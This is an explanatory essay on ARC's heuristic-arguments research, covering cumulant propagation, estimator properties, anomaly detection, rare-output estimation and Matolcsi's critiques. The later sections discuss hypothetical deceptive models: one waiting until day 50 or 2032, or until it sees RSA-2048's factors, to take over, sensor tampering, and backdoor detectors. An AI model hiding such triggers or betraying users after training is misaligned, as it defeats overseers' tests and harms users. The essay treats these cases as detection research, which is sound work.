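Lists are useful because there are too many cumulants to track them all. A circuit with 1,000 gates has about 500,000 covariances, 170 million cumulants of three values and 42 billion of four. A short list of the important ones can be processed in time roughly proportional to the square of its length. Two people's arguments can also be combined easily by merging their lists, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the lists or any repetition, as ARC requires.

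Christiano and colleagues say that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than means alone on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that higher cumulants improved them further. They report no experimental results, and they concede that it is easy to construct circuits for which covariance propagation does worse than no estimate at all. ARC returned to cumulants in 2026 to estimate the behavior of networks.

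### A square with a negative average

Of the six properties that ARC wanted, cumulant propagation lacks only respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The list includes the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z, which are both 0.9, but leaves out the covariance of X and Z. The algorithm then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as follows:

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

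A square can't have a negative average. The error comes from setting the missing covariance to 0 by default. Two variables that both correlate so strongly with Y must also correlate with each other, and their covariance has to be between 0.62 and 1.

Replacing every negative estimate of a square with 0 would break linearity, because the estimates for the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. It would also discard everything the algorithm had found out about the quantity. Christiano and colleagues also reject ignoring the argument that caused the problem, because the same type of argument is often persuasive. For example, if A, B, C and D all have mean 0, and Cov(A, B) and Cov(C, D) are both 1, then those covariances are a good reason to estimate the average of ABCD as 1 instead of 0. An estimator that discarded such arguments whenever they might cause problems could end up discarding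 nearly all of them.

A better repair is to fill the gap with the maximum entropy guess, meaning the one that belongs to the most uncertain distribution consistent with the known facts. Here it is

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.9 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.81.

This amounts to assuming that X and Z are related only through Y. The average of the square is then −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42. Because the guess comes from a real probability distribution, no square can get a negative average. Christiano and colleagues think the guess is probably the right answer in this case.

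The same repair works for longer chains. Suppose five variables each have variance 1, neighboring variables have covariance 0.9, and the other covariances are unknown. Setting the unknown covariances to zero gives y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ a variance of −2.2. Setting them to 0.81 for variables two steps apart, 0.729 for three steps, and so on gives a variance of about 1.06, and the calculation takes time proportional to the length of the chain. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether a similar shortcut exists for an arbitrary pattern of unknown covariances.

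### Where maximum entropy stops working

Missing covariances are a mild problem, since an algorithm can avoid gaps by tracking every pair of variables. There are too many higher cumulants to track them all, and the maximum entropy guess for the missing ones may not exist.

Suppose X has mean 0 and variance 1. Its third and fifth cumulants are 0, its fourth is 100, and nobody has calculated its sixth. These values give an average of 103 for X⁴. If the sixth cumulant is set to 0, the average of X⁶ is 15 + 15 × 100 = 1,515. Then

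E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 × 1 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

(The paper prints −8,485 because it uses 100 for the average of X⁴.) The average of X⁶ must be at least 103², or 10,609, to be consistent with the other values, so the sixth cumulant can't be close to 0.

Maximum entropy doesn't give a better estimate of the average of X⁶. If a normal variable is replaced with 100 or −100 once in a million times, its variance hardly changes, but the average of X⁴ rises by about 100, as required, and the average of X⁶ rises by about a million. Replacing it with ±1,000 once in ten billion times also adds about 100 to the average of X⁴, but adds about 100 million to the average of X⁶. Rarer and larger exceptions bring the distribution ever closer to the normal one, which has the highest entropy for its variance. So there is always a distribution with higher entropy, and the average of X⁶ grows without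 limit as the exceptions become rarer and larger.

In other cases a maximum entropy distribution exists but takes too much computation to find. Suppose we know the joint distribution of every five of six variables, and lack only the joint cumulant of all six. Christiano and colleagues knew of no way to approximate the maximum entropy guess in polynomial time. Xu's 2023 objection to maximum entropy, that an unconnected gate could change the estimates for its own inputs, would apply even if the guess could be computed quickly.

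All of these failures occur when a long sum is known to be positive but the terms added so far give a negative number. An estimate of 0 would mean that the remaining terms exactly cancel the known ones, and there is no reason to expect that. Christiano and colleagues believed that a better answer must exist, and wrote that otherwise some of their optimism about heuristic estimates would be in doubt. In 2022, finding an algorithm without this defect was their main research priority for formalizing the presumption of independence.

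### Respecting proofs with linear programming

A different algorithm respects proofs but lacks another of the six properties. Chapter 9 of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a doctoral thesis mostly about forecasts, covers estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1.

The algorithm there, as Christiano and colleagues summarize it in their 2024 paper, lists all the constraints that linearity and respect for proofs place on its estimates. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find numbers that satisfy them all. A negative estimate for a provably positive quantity would violate one of the constraints, so it can't occur.

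But the constraints allow too many different estimates. Let a, b and c be the estimates for A, for B and for "A and B". Simple proofs require c to be at least 0 and at least a + b − 1, and at most the smaller of a and b. If a and b are both 1/2, then c can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The presumption of independence gives 1/4, but the constraints don't favor that value over the others. Christiano and colleagues added that uninformative arguments can change the algorithm's estimates, which violates the rule about irrelevant arguments. They concluded that linearity and respect for proofs were too weak, and looked for a further property that would exclude unnatural estimators.

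### Unpredictable errors

The proposed principle was that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

The example in the 2024 paper is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Given no arguments, the estimator G should estimate 4.5 for each of the 20 digits and 90 for the sum. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

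Before seeing the first proof, what should G expect its estimate to be afterward? It will be the new digit plus 19 × 4.5 = 85.5, and its best guess for the digit is 4.5, so the answer is 90, its current estimate. Christiano and colleagues call the general rule iterated estimation. If a set of arguments S contains a smaller set S₀, then

G( G(Y | S) | S₀ ) = G(Y | S₀).

The outer G has to guess what it would say with all the arguments in S, but may use only those in S₀.

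An estimator can satisfy this rule and still make predictable errors. Suppose Y = a + b, where a and b are each +1 or −1 with no reason to favor either. The sensible estimate of Y given a is a. An estimator that outputs 2a instead still satisfies the rule, because its expected later estimate is 0, the same as its estimate before a is known. But its later estimate is too high on average when a is +1 and too low when a is −1.

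Error orthogonality rules this out. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets S₁ and S₂ contained in S, it requires that

G( (Y − G(Y | S)) × G(X | S₁) | S₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error left in the estimate of Y after all the arguments in S. Under the rule, G should expect no correlation between this error and any estimate it could have made from the same arguments or fewer. In the overreaction example, let X be Y, let S and S₁ both contain only the value of a, and let S₂ be empty. The error is b − a and the estimate is 2a. Their product, 2ab − 2a², has an expected value of −2, so the estimate breaks the rule, though halving it would fix this.

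S has to contain S₁, because an estimate that uses additional arguments may well predict the error. For example, suppose that S is empty in the sum of digits, so the estimate of Y is 90, and that X is the digit for √101. Someone who knows that digit can partly predict how far the sum will be from 90. If S₂ is also empty, the expected product is 8.25, the variance of a random digit.

Both rules copy laws about conditional averages in ordinary probability theory, but they are hard to use for finding an estimator. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation with a special case that makes G return its current estimate of Y whenever it recognizes that it is estimating one of its own outputs. Christiano and colleagues wanted the property to follow from how G works in general, and they left open whether this trick is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs. Also, even the simplest consequence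 of either rule concerns an expression that contains the whole program G, which offers little guidance on what G should do with a simple sum or product.

### Accuracy over a distribution

They therefore tried a version that doesn't require G to estimate itself. Choose a probability distribution D over mathematical expressions, and let X be some number that is easy to calculate for each of them. An estimator f is X-accurate if

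the average over D of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0.

This holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to the estimate can't reduce its average squared error. If X is always 1, the condition is that the errors average out to 0, which corresponds to iterated estimation. If X is f, the condition is that the errors are uncorrelated with the estimates, which corresponds to error orthogonality. The idea came from research on algorithmic fairness, where "multiaccuracy" describes a predictor that appears unbiased under a whole set of statistical tests.

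For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables, and let the estimator be 3c₂. Its error, 2c₁, averages 0 and is uncorrelated with its estimates. But the estimator isn't c₁-accurate, because the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2, not 0. Adding 2c₁ to the estimator would make it exact.

Accuracy also suggests a way to merge arguments that lead to different estimates. Linear regression, the standard method for finding the best weighted sum of several predictors, gives a result that is accurate with respect to each of them. Finding the weights requires knowing how strongly the predictors are correlated over D. Christiano and colleagues tested this approach on two problems, and it failed in a different way on each.

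### Merging partial sums

One problem is to estimate the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0. This contains the main difficulty of arithmetic circuits, since linearity takes care of addition. A formula from 1918, Isserlis's theorem, gives the exact answer. For four variables it is

E[ABCD] = Cov(A, B)Cov(C, D) + Cov(A, C)Cov(B, D) + Cov(A, D)Cov(B, C),

with one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables have about 655 million such pairings, and 40 have about 3 × 10²³.

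A heuristic argument can add up the terms for only some of the pairings. This can be fast even for a large selection if it has the right structure. For example, we can divide 40 variables into ten groups of four and allow only pairs within a group. That covers 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pairings, but we only have to multiply ten sums of three terms each.

To merge the results of two arguments, we need to know how many pairings they share. Suppose each argument selects 100 pairings. If they share none, we should add the two results, and if they share all 100, we should average them. If they share 50, the best weight for each result is 2/3 in the distribution that Christiano and colleagues chose, where the covariances are independent random numbers with mean 0.

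They prove that computing this size is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Given a logical puzzle, they construct one selection with a pairing for each assignment of true and false to the variables, and another that includes, of these pairings, only those whose assignments satisfy every condition of the puzzle. The size of the overlap is then the number of solutions. The proof excludes only exact merges that are weighted sums, but they conjecture that no other efficient merge would be accurate either.

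Approximate merging is sometimes possible with an algorithm that draws random pairings from one selection and checks how many belong to the other. ARC was thus using sampling inside a method meant to avoid it, although the algorithm samples pairings rather than values of the variables. The algorithm's running time grows quickly when the arguments nearly duplicate each other. Christiano and colleagues believed that a modified regression would be fast in every case but would make errors that its own estimates could predict.

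### Merging by multiplication

The other problem is to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products from all possible choices. Calculating the permanent is closely related to the 2022 example of round trips through towns, and is also #P-hard.

Three quick estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums, or only the total of all the entries, treat different parts of the choice as independent. For example, the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

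| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the rows | 1/2 × 3 × 7 | 10.5 |
| From the columns | 1/2 × 4 × 6 | 12 |
| From the total | 1/8 × 10² | 12.5 |
| Rows × columns / total | 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 | 10.08 |

The last line merges the other three by treating the rows and columns as independent corrections to the crudest estimate, as in the 2022 paper. The merged estimate can't be negative if the table has no negative entries. But it isn't accurate in the required sense, because it multiplies the corrections and accuracy is about adding them.

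Linear regression merges the three estimates accurately, but gives the estimate from the total a negative weight. In a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the estimate from the total is slightly positive, so the merged estimate is slightly negative, even though the permanent of a table without negative entries is never negative. One could return a fixed positive number for all such tables and adjust the regression elsewhere to compensate, but this would discard the three estimates where they work best.

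Christiano and colleagues thought that having to choose D was perhaps an even greater limitation. An estimate is supposed to express what follows from a given set of arguments, and Y usually doesn't come from any natural population of expressions. They abandoned the idea of replacing the earlier rules with accuracy, and by the end of the paper they had found neither a property that satisfied them nor an estimator with such a property.

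### More time and more arguments

Iterated estimation closely resembles the theorem of expected future expectations that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors. In both, a program's estimate of its own better-informed estimate should equal its current estimate. Error orthogonality has a partial counterpart in the self-trust theorem, which also concerns the product of the true value and a quantity that depends on the later estimate. The self-trust theorem prevents a logical inductor's market from expecting its high prices to be too high.

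A logical inductor's estimates become better informed as time passes, without anyone choosing what the market will learn, whereas ARC's estimator becomes better informed only when someone gives it more arguments. More time with the same arguments doesn't change its estimate. Iterated estimation applies to every larger set of arguments, including one selected because it raises the estimate. A Bayesian who knew about the selection would expect a rise, so the rule makes sense only if G ignores how people chose the arguments. The 2024 paper lists cherry-picking as an unsolved problem.

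The theorem is weaker than ARC's rule, because it holds only in the limit, while the rule is exact and applies to every expression. But the theorem is true of an algorithm that exists, and it follows from the requirement that no trader can exploit the market, since a trader who could foresee a rise in price would buy now and sell later. ARC's rule doesn't follow from any comparable principle, so a programmer could satisfy it with a special case.

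In their discussion of related work, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that logical induction resembles their project. They describe a logical inductor as a form of online learning, which gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. They write that this makes it inductive, whereas they want to derive estimates deductively from given arguments, a contrast the 2022 paper had also drawn. They do not mention the theorem about later expectations, and name the law of iterated expectations from probability theory as their model. They also compare their arguments to the bounded observers in Barak's essays. Barak wanted estimates that look reasonable to a large, fixed class of observers, while ARC's estimates have to satisfy only the arguments supplied.

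The law of iterated expectations is textbook material, and it is enough to explain the resemblance. Applying the law to a program's guesses about its own output is less usual. "Logical Induction" had done so eight years earlier, and Christiano knew that work, so some influence is plausible. But ARC could not have reused the proof, because it depends on traders and prices that a heuristic estimator doesn't have.

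## 2022 to 2025: using heuristic arguments on trained models

ARC had two uses in mind for a heuristic estimator before it had a satisfactory one. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag cases where a network produces a normal-looking output through a different mechanism than in training. Low probability estimation would predict failures too rare to show up in tests.

### The usual reason for a picture of a diamond

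*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reuses the vault example from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). If a robber swaps in a fake diamond between two frames of the video, the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation, that light is reflecting from a stable object, no longer applies. ARC wanted to find inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual.

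The proposed procedure assumes that an explanation has parts that one can keep or drop, like the items on a list of cumulants.

1. Explain why the diamond usually appears safe in the training cases.
2. Choose a small number ε, larger than the share of those appearances that tampering could have caused.
3. Call a selection of parts plausibly good if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the appearances in training.
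4. For a new case, find the plausibly good selection that accounts for the picture least well. If it fails to account for the picture, raise an alarm.

Suppose 99.99 percent of the diamond's appearances in training occur because nobody tries to steal it, 0.01 percent come from tampering that nobody noticed, and ε is 0.02 percent. Then the part "nobody tries to steal it" is plausibly a good explanation by itself. It can't account for a new picture that results from tampering, so the procedure raises an alarm. But the procedure also raises an alarm when the AI stops its first thief with a clever defense, because the explanation can't account for that picture either.

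### Adding a second sensor

ARC's suggested repair uses a pressure plate under the diamond as well as the camera. Suppose that in training both sensors report the diamond 90 percent of the time, and neither reports it the other 10 percent. If they were independent, they would both report it only 81 percent of the time. The difference, 0.09, is their covariance, which arises because the diamond affects both sensors.

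A selection of parts must now explain nearly all of this covariance in training, as well as each sensor's reading in the new case, taken separately. Among the selections that do both, the procedure looks for the one that explains the least of the agreement between the two new readings.

| New case | What accounts for each reading | Can the selection leave the agreement unexplained? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
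| A defense saves the diamond | The defense keeps the diamond safe, and the diamond affects both sensors | No. The training cases already require the link from the diamond to the covariance. | No |
| A robber tampers with both sensors | Tampering affects the camera, and tampering affects the plate | Yes. The training cases hardly need a link from tampering to the covariance, so the selection can omit it. | Yes |

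The procedure therefore looks for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. If the diamond is safe, they meet at the diamond, whether or not there is a thief, but tampering produces the readings without involving the diamond.

ARC thought this could work for simple explanations such as those in cumulant propagation, but set the approach aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like. The outcome depends heavily on which selections the procedure may consider. If the procedure could drop individual cases at will, it could always leave the new case unexplained and would raise an alarm every time.

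ARC also hoped to catch a network that behaves well only until it sees a chance to seize power. Filan asked Xu about an AI that checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50. It follows the same rule throughout, so its mechanism arguably never changes. Xu replied that if training covered only the first 40 days, an explanation of the AI's good behavior must include that the day was always below 50. That stops being true on day 50, which should set off the alarm.

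By the same logic, a harmless program that has never seen a date in 2024 would set off an alarm on New Year's Day. Xu considered such alarms tolerable when new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. After a million training cases, only about one new case in a million should involve something the network has never done before. This limit does not apply once the distribution changes.

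### Tests with other detectors

ARC proposed backdoors as a first test. A backdoor is a trigger that somebody trains into a network, such as a small mark that makes an image classifier give the wrong answer. ARC wrote that any workable method should detect backdoors, because the normal and triggered outputs clearly have different mechanisms. The published tests below used detectors that were not based on heuristic arguments.

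*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used language models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears and to make systematic errors when the name is Bob. An anomaly detector fitted a normal distribution to measurements from inside the network on Alice's easy questions. It scored harder questions by their distance from that distribution, to test whether Bob's were farther away than Alice's. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detectors on such models. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

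Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got better results by measuring how well a set of trusted examples accounts for a new output. On image classifiers with backdoors, their detector scored an average of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, against 0.83 for the next best method. The score, out of 1, measures how well a defense stops attacks without reducing accuracy. The detector also outperformed other methods on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models deliberately made hard to inspect. These results are encouraging for anomaly detection, but they don't test ARC's approach. Backdoors are also more artificial than the difference between a real diamond and a convincing picture of one.

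### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Low probability estimation deals with harm rates too small to measure by sampling. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. It could pass every test before then. But developers could choose an input distribution broad enough to include inputs that look like 2032, estimate the harm rate on that distribution, and train the model to lower that rate.

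*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested four methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model output a particular rare token (a word or part of a word). The models were three small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. Each reads a string of tokens and outputs the one it scores highest out of 48,262 possible tokens.

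Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish words. Each input had 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,536 times per estimate, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

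Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, that input counts for a thousandth as much. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) alters the token probabilities at each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can also favor particular combinations of tokens.

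The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, and uses a bell curve to estimate how often that gap would close. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the closest of the four to a heuristic argument. It splits the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output into two parts, one for a direction that favors the target and one for everything else. It chooses the parts to be uncorrelated across the sampled inputs, then presumes that they are independent.

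Suppose the target appears only when each of its two parts meets a condition that holds once in 10,000 inputs, and the two conditions are independent. The true probability is one in 100 million. In 65,536 samples, each condition holds about six or seven times, but the two almost certainly won't both hold in any one sample. QLD pairs the first part of every sample with the second part of every sample, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. About 43 of these meet both conditions, so the estimate is about one in 100 million.

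Wu and Hilton measured error with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

It is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to q. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. An estimate of 0 would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

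| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD, the method closest to heuristic arguments, did worse than importance sampling at every model size. It beat both importance sampling methods on only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish words with the one-layer model. Using many more samples improved QLD, but its loss leveled off above theirs. Wu and Hilton concluded that the presumption of independence was the problem. Two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, a normal variable with mean 0 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

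QLD is also only a partial test of ARC's idea, because it gets the distribution of the two parts from samples instead of deriving it from the weights, as a fully deductive estimate would.

Wu and Hilton still saw reasons to look for methods of this kind. Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that triggers the failure, for example when a network computes a cryptographic function like SHA-256. Training a network to lower an importance sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the network on them. An estimator that doesn't search for such inputs might allow a new kind of training.

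### What followed the 2024 experiment

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and distributions but objected to the fitted curve, because real developers wouldn't know the true probabilities needed to fit it. Without the curve, the importance sampling methods often estimated 0 for the rarest tokens, so the paper introduced an error measure that stays finite when the estimate is 0 and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

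They also proposed a new estimator that works on the network's internal numbers and approaches the rare output in stages. If one case in ten gets through each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. The new estimator was more accurate than QLD on all three models when measured by squared error on a logarithmic scale, which treats over- and underestimates alike. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophes might prefer that bias, but it doesn't show that presuming independence was correct. The new estimator makes a similar assumption, since by default it models the internal numbers as independent.

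Researchers have since applied sampling methods to larger models. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but use its internal representations to regularly shift their effort toward partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This made estimates more efficient and reliable on safety-related tasks, including with modern large models. ARC had hoped that looking inside the network would replace sampling, but here it helped to guide sampling.

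### Compact proofs

ARC had given up on formal proof for complex networks, but Gross and colleagues still pursued it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and tried to reduce the computation it requires. They studied one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Running such a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but this takes about 17 million runs even for four numbers with 64 possible values each. Someone who understands how the network finds the largest number can prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation.

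*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher bound or a proof that takes less computation, so the method also measures how good an explanation is. ARC's 2022 formula for scoring arguments had a similar purpose.

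The main obstacle was that small, unstructured errors accumulated. An explanation describes the weights only approximately, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the leftover errors push the answer in the wrong direction. For example, 10,000 errors of size 0.01 add up to 100 in the worst case, but typically to about 1 if their signs are independent. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst-case guarantee with a heuristic one about the typical case, which is essentially what ARC wanted. Their networks also lacked some standard components of larger transformers, so it remained unclear how far full proofs could be extended.

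### The no-coincidence principle

Both of ARC's intended uses assume that a network's surprising behavior has an explanation. Gowers had proposed a similar idea for mathematics, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that an outrageous coincidence must have a reason. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is within a trillionth of a whole number, and the theory of elliptic curves explains why.

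ARC's "A computational no-coincidence principle" turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and it has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit acts like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−1024), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

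A circuit with property P would therefore be an outrageous coincidence unless something in its structure explained it. The conjecture is that there is a fast program V that takes a circuit and a string of advice π, no longer than some fixed power of the circuit's size, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some π makes V accept;
- for at least 99 percent of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

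The advice π serves as the explanation. Without the second condition, a program that accepted everything would satisfy the conjecture. But V may accept some circuits that lack property P, so π doesn't have to be a proof. If V never accepted such a circuit, every circuit with property P would have a short proof of it, and computer scientists doubt such proofs always exist.

This conjecture is related to soundness, the 2022 idea that every true statement is plausible for some reason, but it is narrower. It is easier to study because it concerns one property of circuits and doesn't depend on an unspecified estimator. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists a follow-up by John Dunbar that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture.

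Even if the conjecture is true, π might be impossible to find in practice, especially if someone has scrambled the network's weights. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it appears in the weights.

The Hadamard conjecture may be a counterexample to the broader principle. The conjecture is that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reported that mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it but that ARC had found no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that nobody has found.

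### Matolcsi on finding explanations

Matolcsi left ARC after losing confidence in its plans. Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at about zero and reported that colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20 percent. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended Matolcsi's three critical posts to ARC's readers.

Matolcsi thought the most serious obstacle to finding explanations was that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. A language model that reads "Barack" outputs "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text. An explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" as a brute fact, it won't show whether the model is only pretending.

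In 2025 ARC planned to use an automated search with a limited computing budget to choose what to explain. Matolcsi saw no way to direct that budget toward possible deception. For instance, if a model had learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, the search might derive the law of gravity that connects these facts, even if the model had never learned the connection.

ARC researchers conceded that they couldn't avoid the problem in realistic uses. By 2026 their answer was bolder. They wanted to explain everything a network computes and accept brute facts only about data from outside the network. For example, ARC had earlier been willing to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. It now wanted to derive from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games.

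ARC would prefer to use the simplest facts about outside data that are enough to derive the network's behavior. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but it makes explaining a network a much larger task. ARC practiced on tiny networks. Those in its *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC presented them as hard test cases.

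### Matolcsi on low probability estimation

Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, called Wu and Hilton's result negative for ARC's methods and doubted that better methods would solve the underlying problems. One problem is that the correlations needed for the estimate may lie in the world and not in the network. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each of these is true of 2 prompts in 10,000. The presumption of independence gives a failure rate of 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, so the real rate could be far higher.

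ARC replied that its estimates only had to reflect the correlations the model had learned. Matolcsi thought this standard was reasonable, but pointed out that a model may have learned nothing about how often people will provoke it, so the estimate would be of little practical use. In more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi also never found out exactly what it means for an estimator to know as much as the model.

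A deceptive model could also behave well until it sees a signal that nobody can produce yet, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. The correct factors would show that the model was running at a later date. Any distribution that developers write down today gives those factors an extremely small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the harm rate would then be almost 0, and training the model to lower it would have no noticeable effect. ARC acknowledged this and said that it would need a more sophisticated version of the method, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

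### Matolcsi on anomaly detection

ARC often worked on an easier version of anomaly detection in which a slow, trusted model T defines the right answer. The task is to notice when a fast, untrusted model U would disagree with T, without running T. ARC thought it would have to solve this version on the way to the general problem. Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, doubted that having T would help much. In chess, for example, T could be a program that searches every possible continuation, and U a neural network that picks good moves quickly. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi couldn't imagine matching the network's internal states to steps in the search.

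Matolcsi expected constant false alarms in the general problem. If a robber attacks with microscopic robots for the first time and the AI shoots them down with its own, the diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the detector would raise an alarm. Others at ARC agreed that a detector trained only on examples would sometimes make this mistake, but they thought it would take stranger events than Matolcsi expected.

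Their proposed solution relied on the inconsistent evidence that incomplete tampering leaves. If an AI tampers with two cameras and we remove half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI is instead honestly defending the diamond, removing half of its actions may let the thief succeed, but both cameras will then show an empty vault. So a detector could predict what each camera would show after only some of the AI's actions, and raise an alarm if the predictions conflict.

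The test fails if the robber also attacks the cameras. An honest AI then has to protect every camera, and removing half of its actions leaves some cameras exposed. This produces the same inconsistency as tampering by the AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness but had no solution. Matolcsi also didn't see why heuristic arguments would be especially useful for the test.

The remaining objection goes back to Filan's example of an AI that waits for day 50. A model that seeks power may behave well in training because that helps it gain power later, and may betray its users for the same reason. Xu responded by treating a condition that had always held in training as part of the mechanism. Matolcsi doubted that any definition of "the usual reason" would catch the betrayal without raising too many false alarms.

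In June 2026, Michael Winer of ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had stated anomaly detection as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for one. He couldn't explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues were still optimistic. ARC had mostly put the problem on hold while it tried to understand why networks perform well.

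## 2025 and 2026: estimating network behavior better than random sampling

In 2025 ARC stopped looking for a complete set of rules for a heuristic estimator and set a performance target instead. It wanted to estimate a network's average output without sampling, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC previously had no way to decide when an estimate was good enough. Researchers can check whether an estimate meets the new target by experiment or by proof, and the target applies directly to failure rates.

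ARC now calls such estimates "mechanistic". ARC's *AlgZoo* treats the term as essentially synonymous with "heuristic argument", except that it refers more naturally to the resulting number than to the reasoning behind it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture that the target is achievable is the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network architecture with parameters θ. It takes a context c and a random input x, and outputs a number. The task is to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over all x for a given c. The estimator G receives θ, c, a tolerance ε and a string of advice π that describes the network's structure. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has some advice π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε above 0:

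- G takes at most a fixed multiple of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network;
- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output:

  E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))];

- G is mechanistic.

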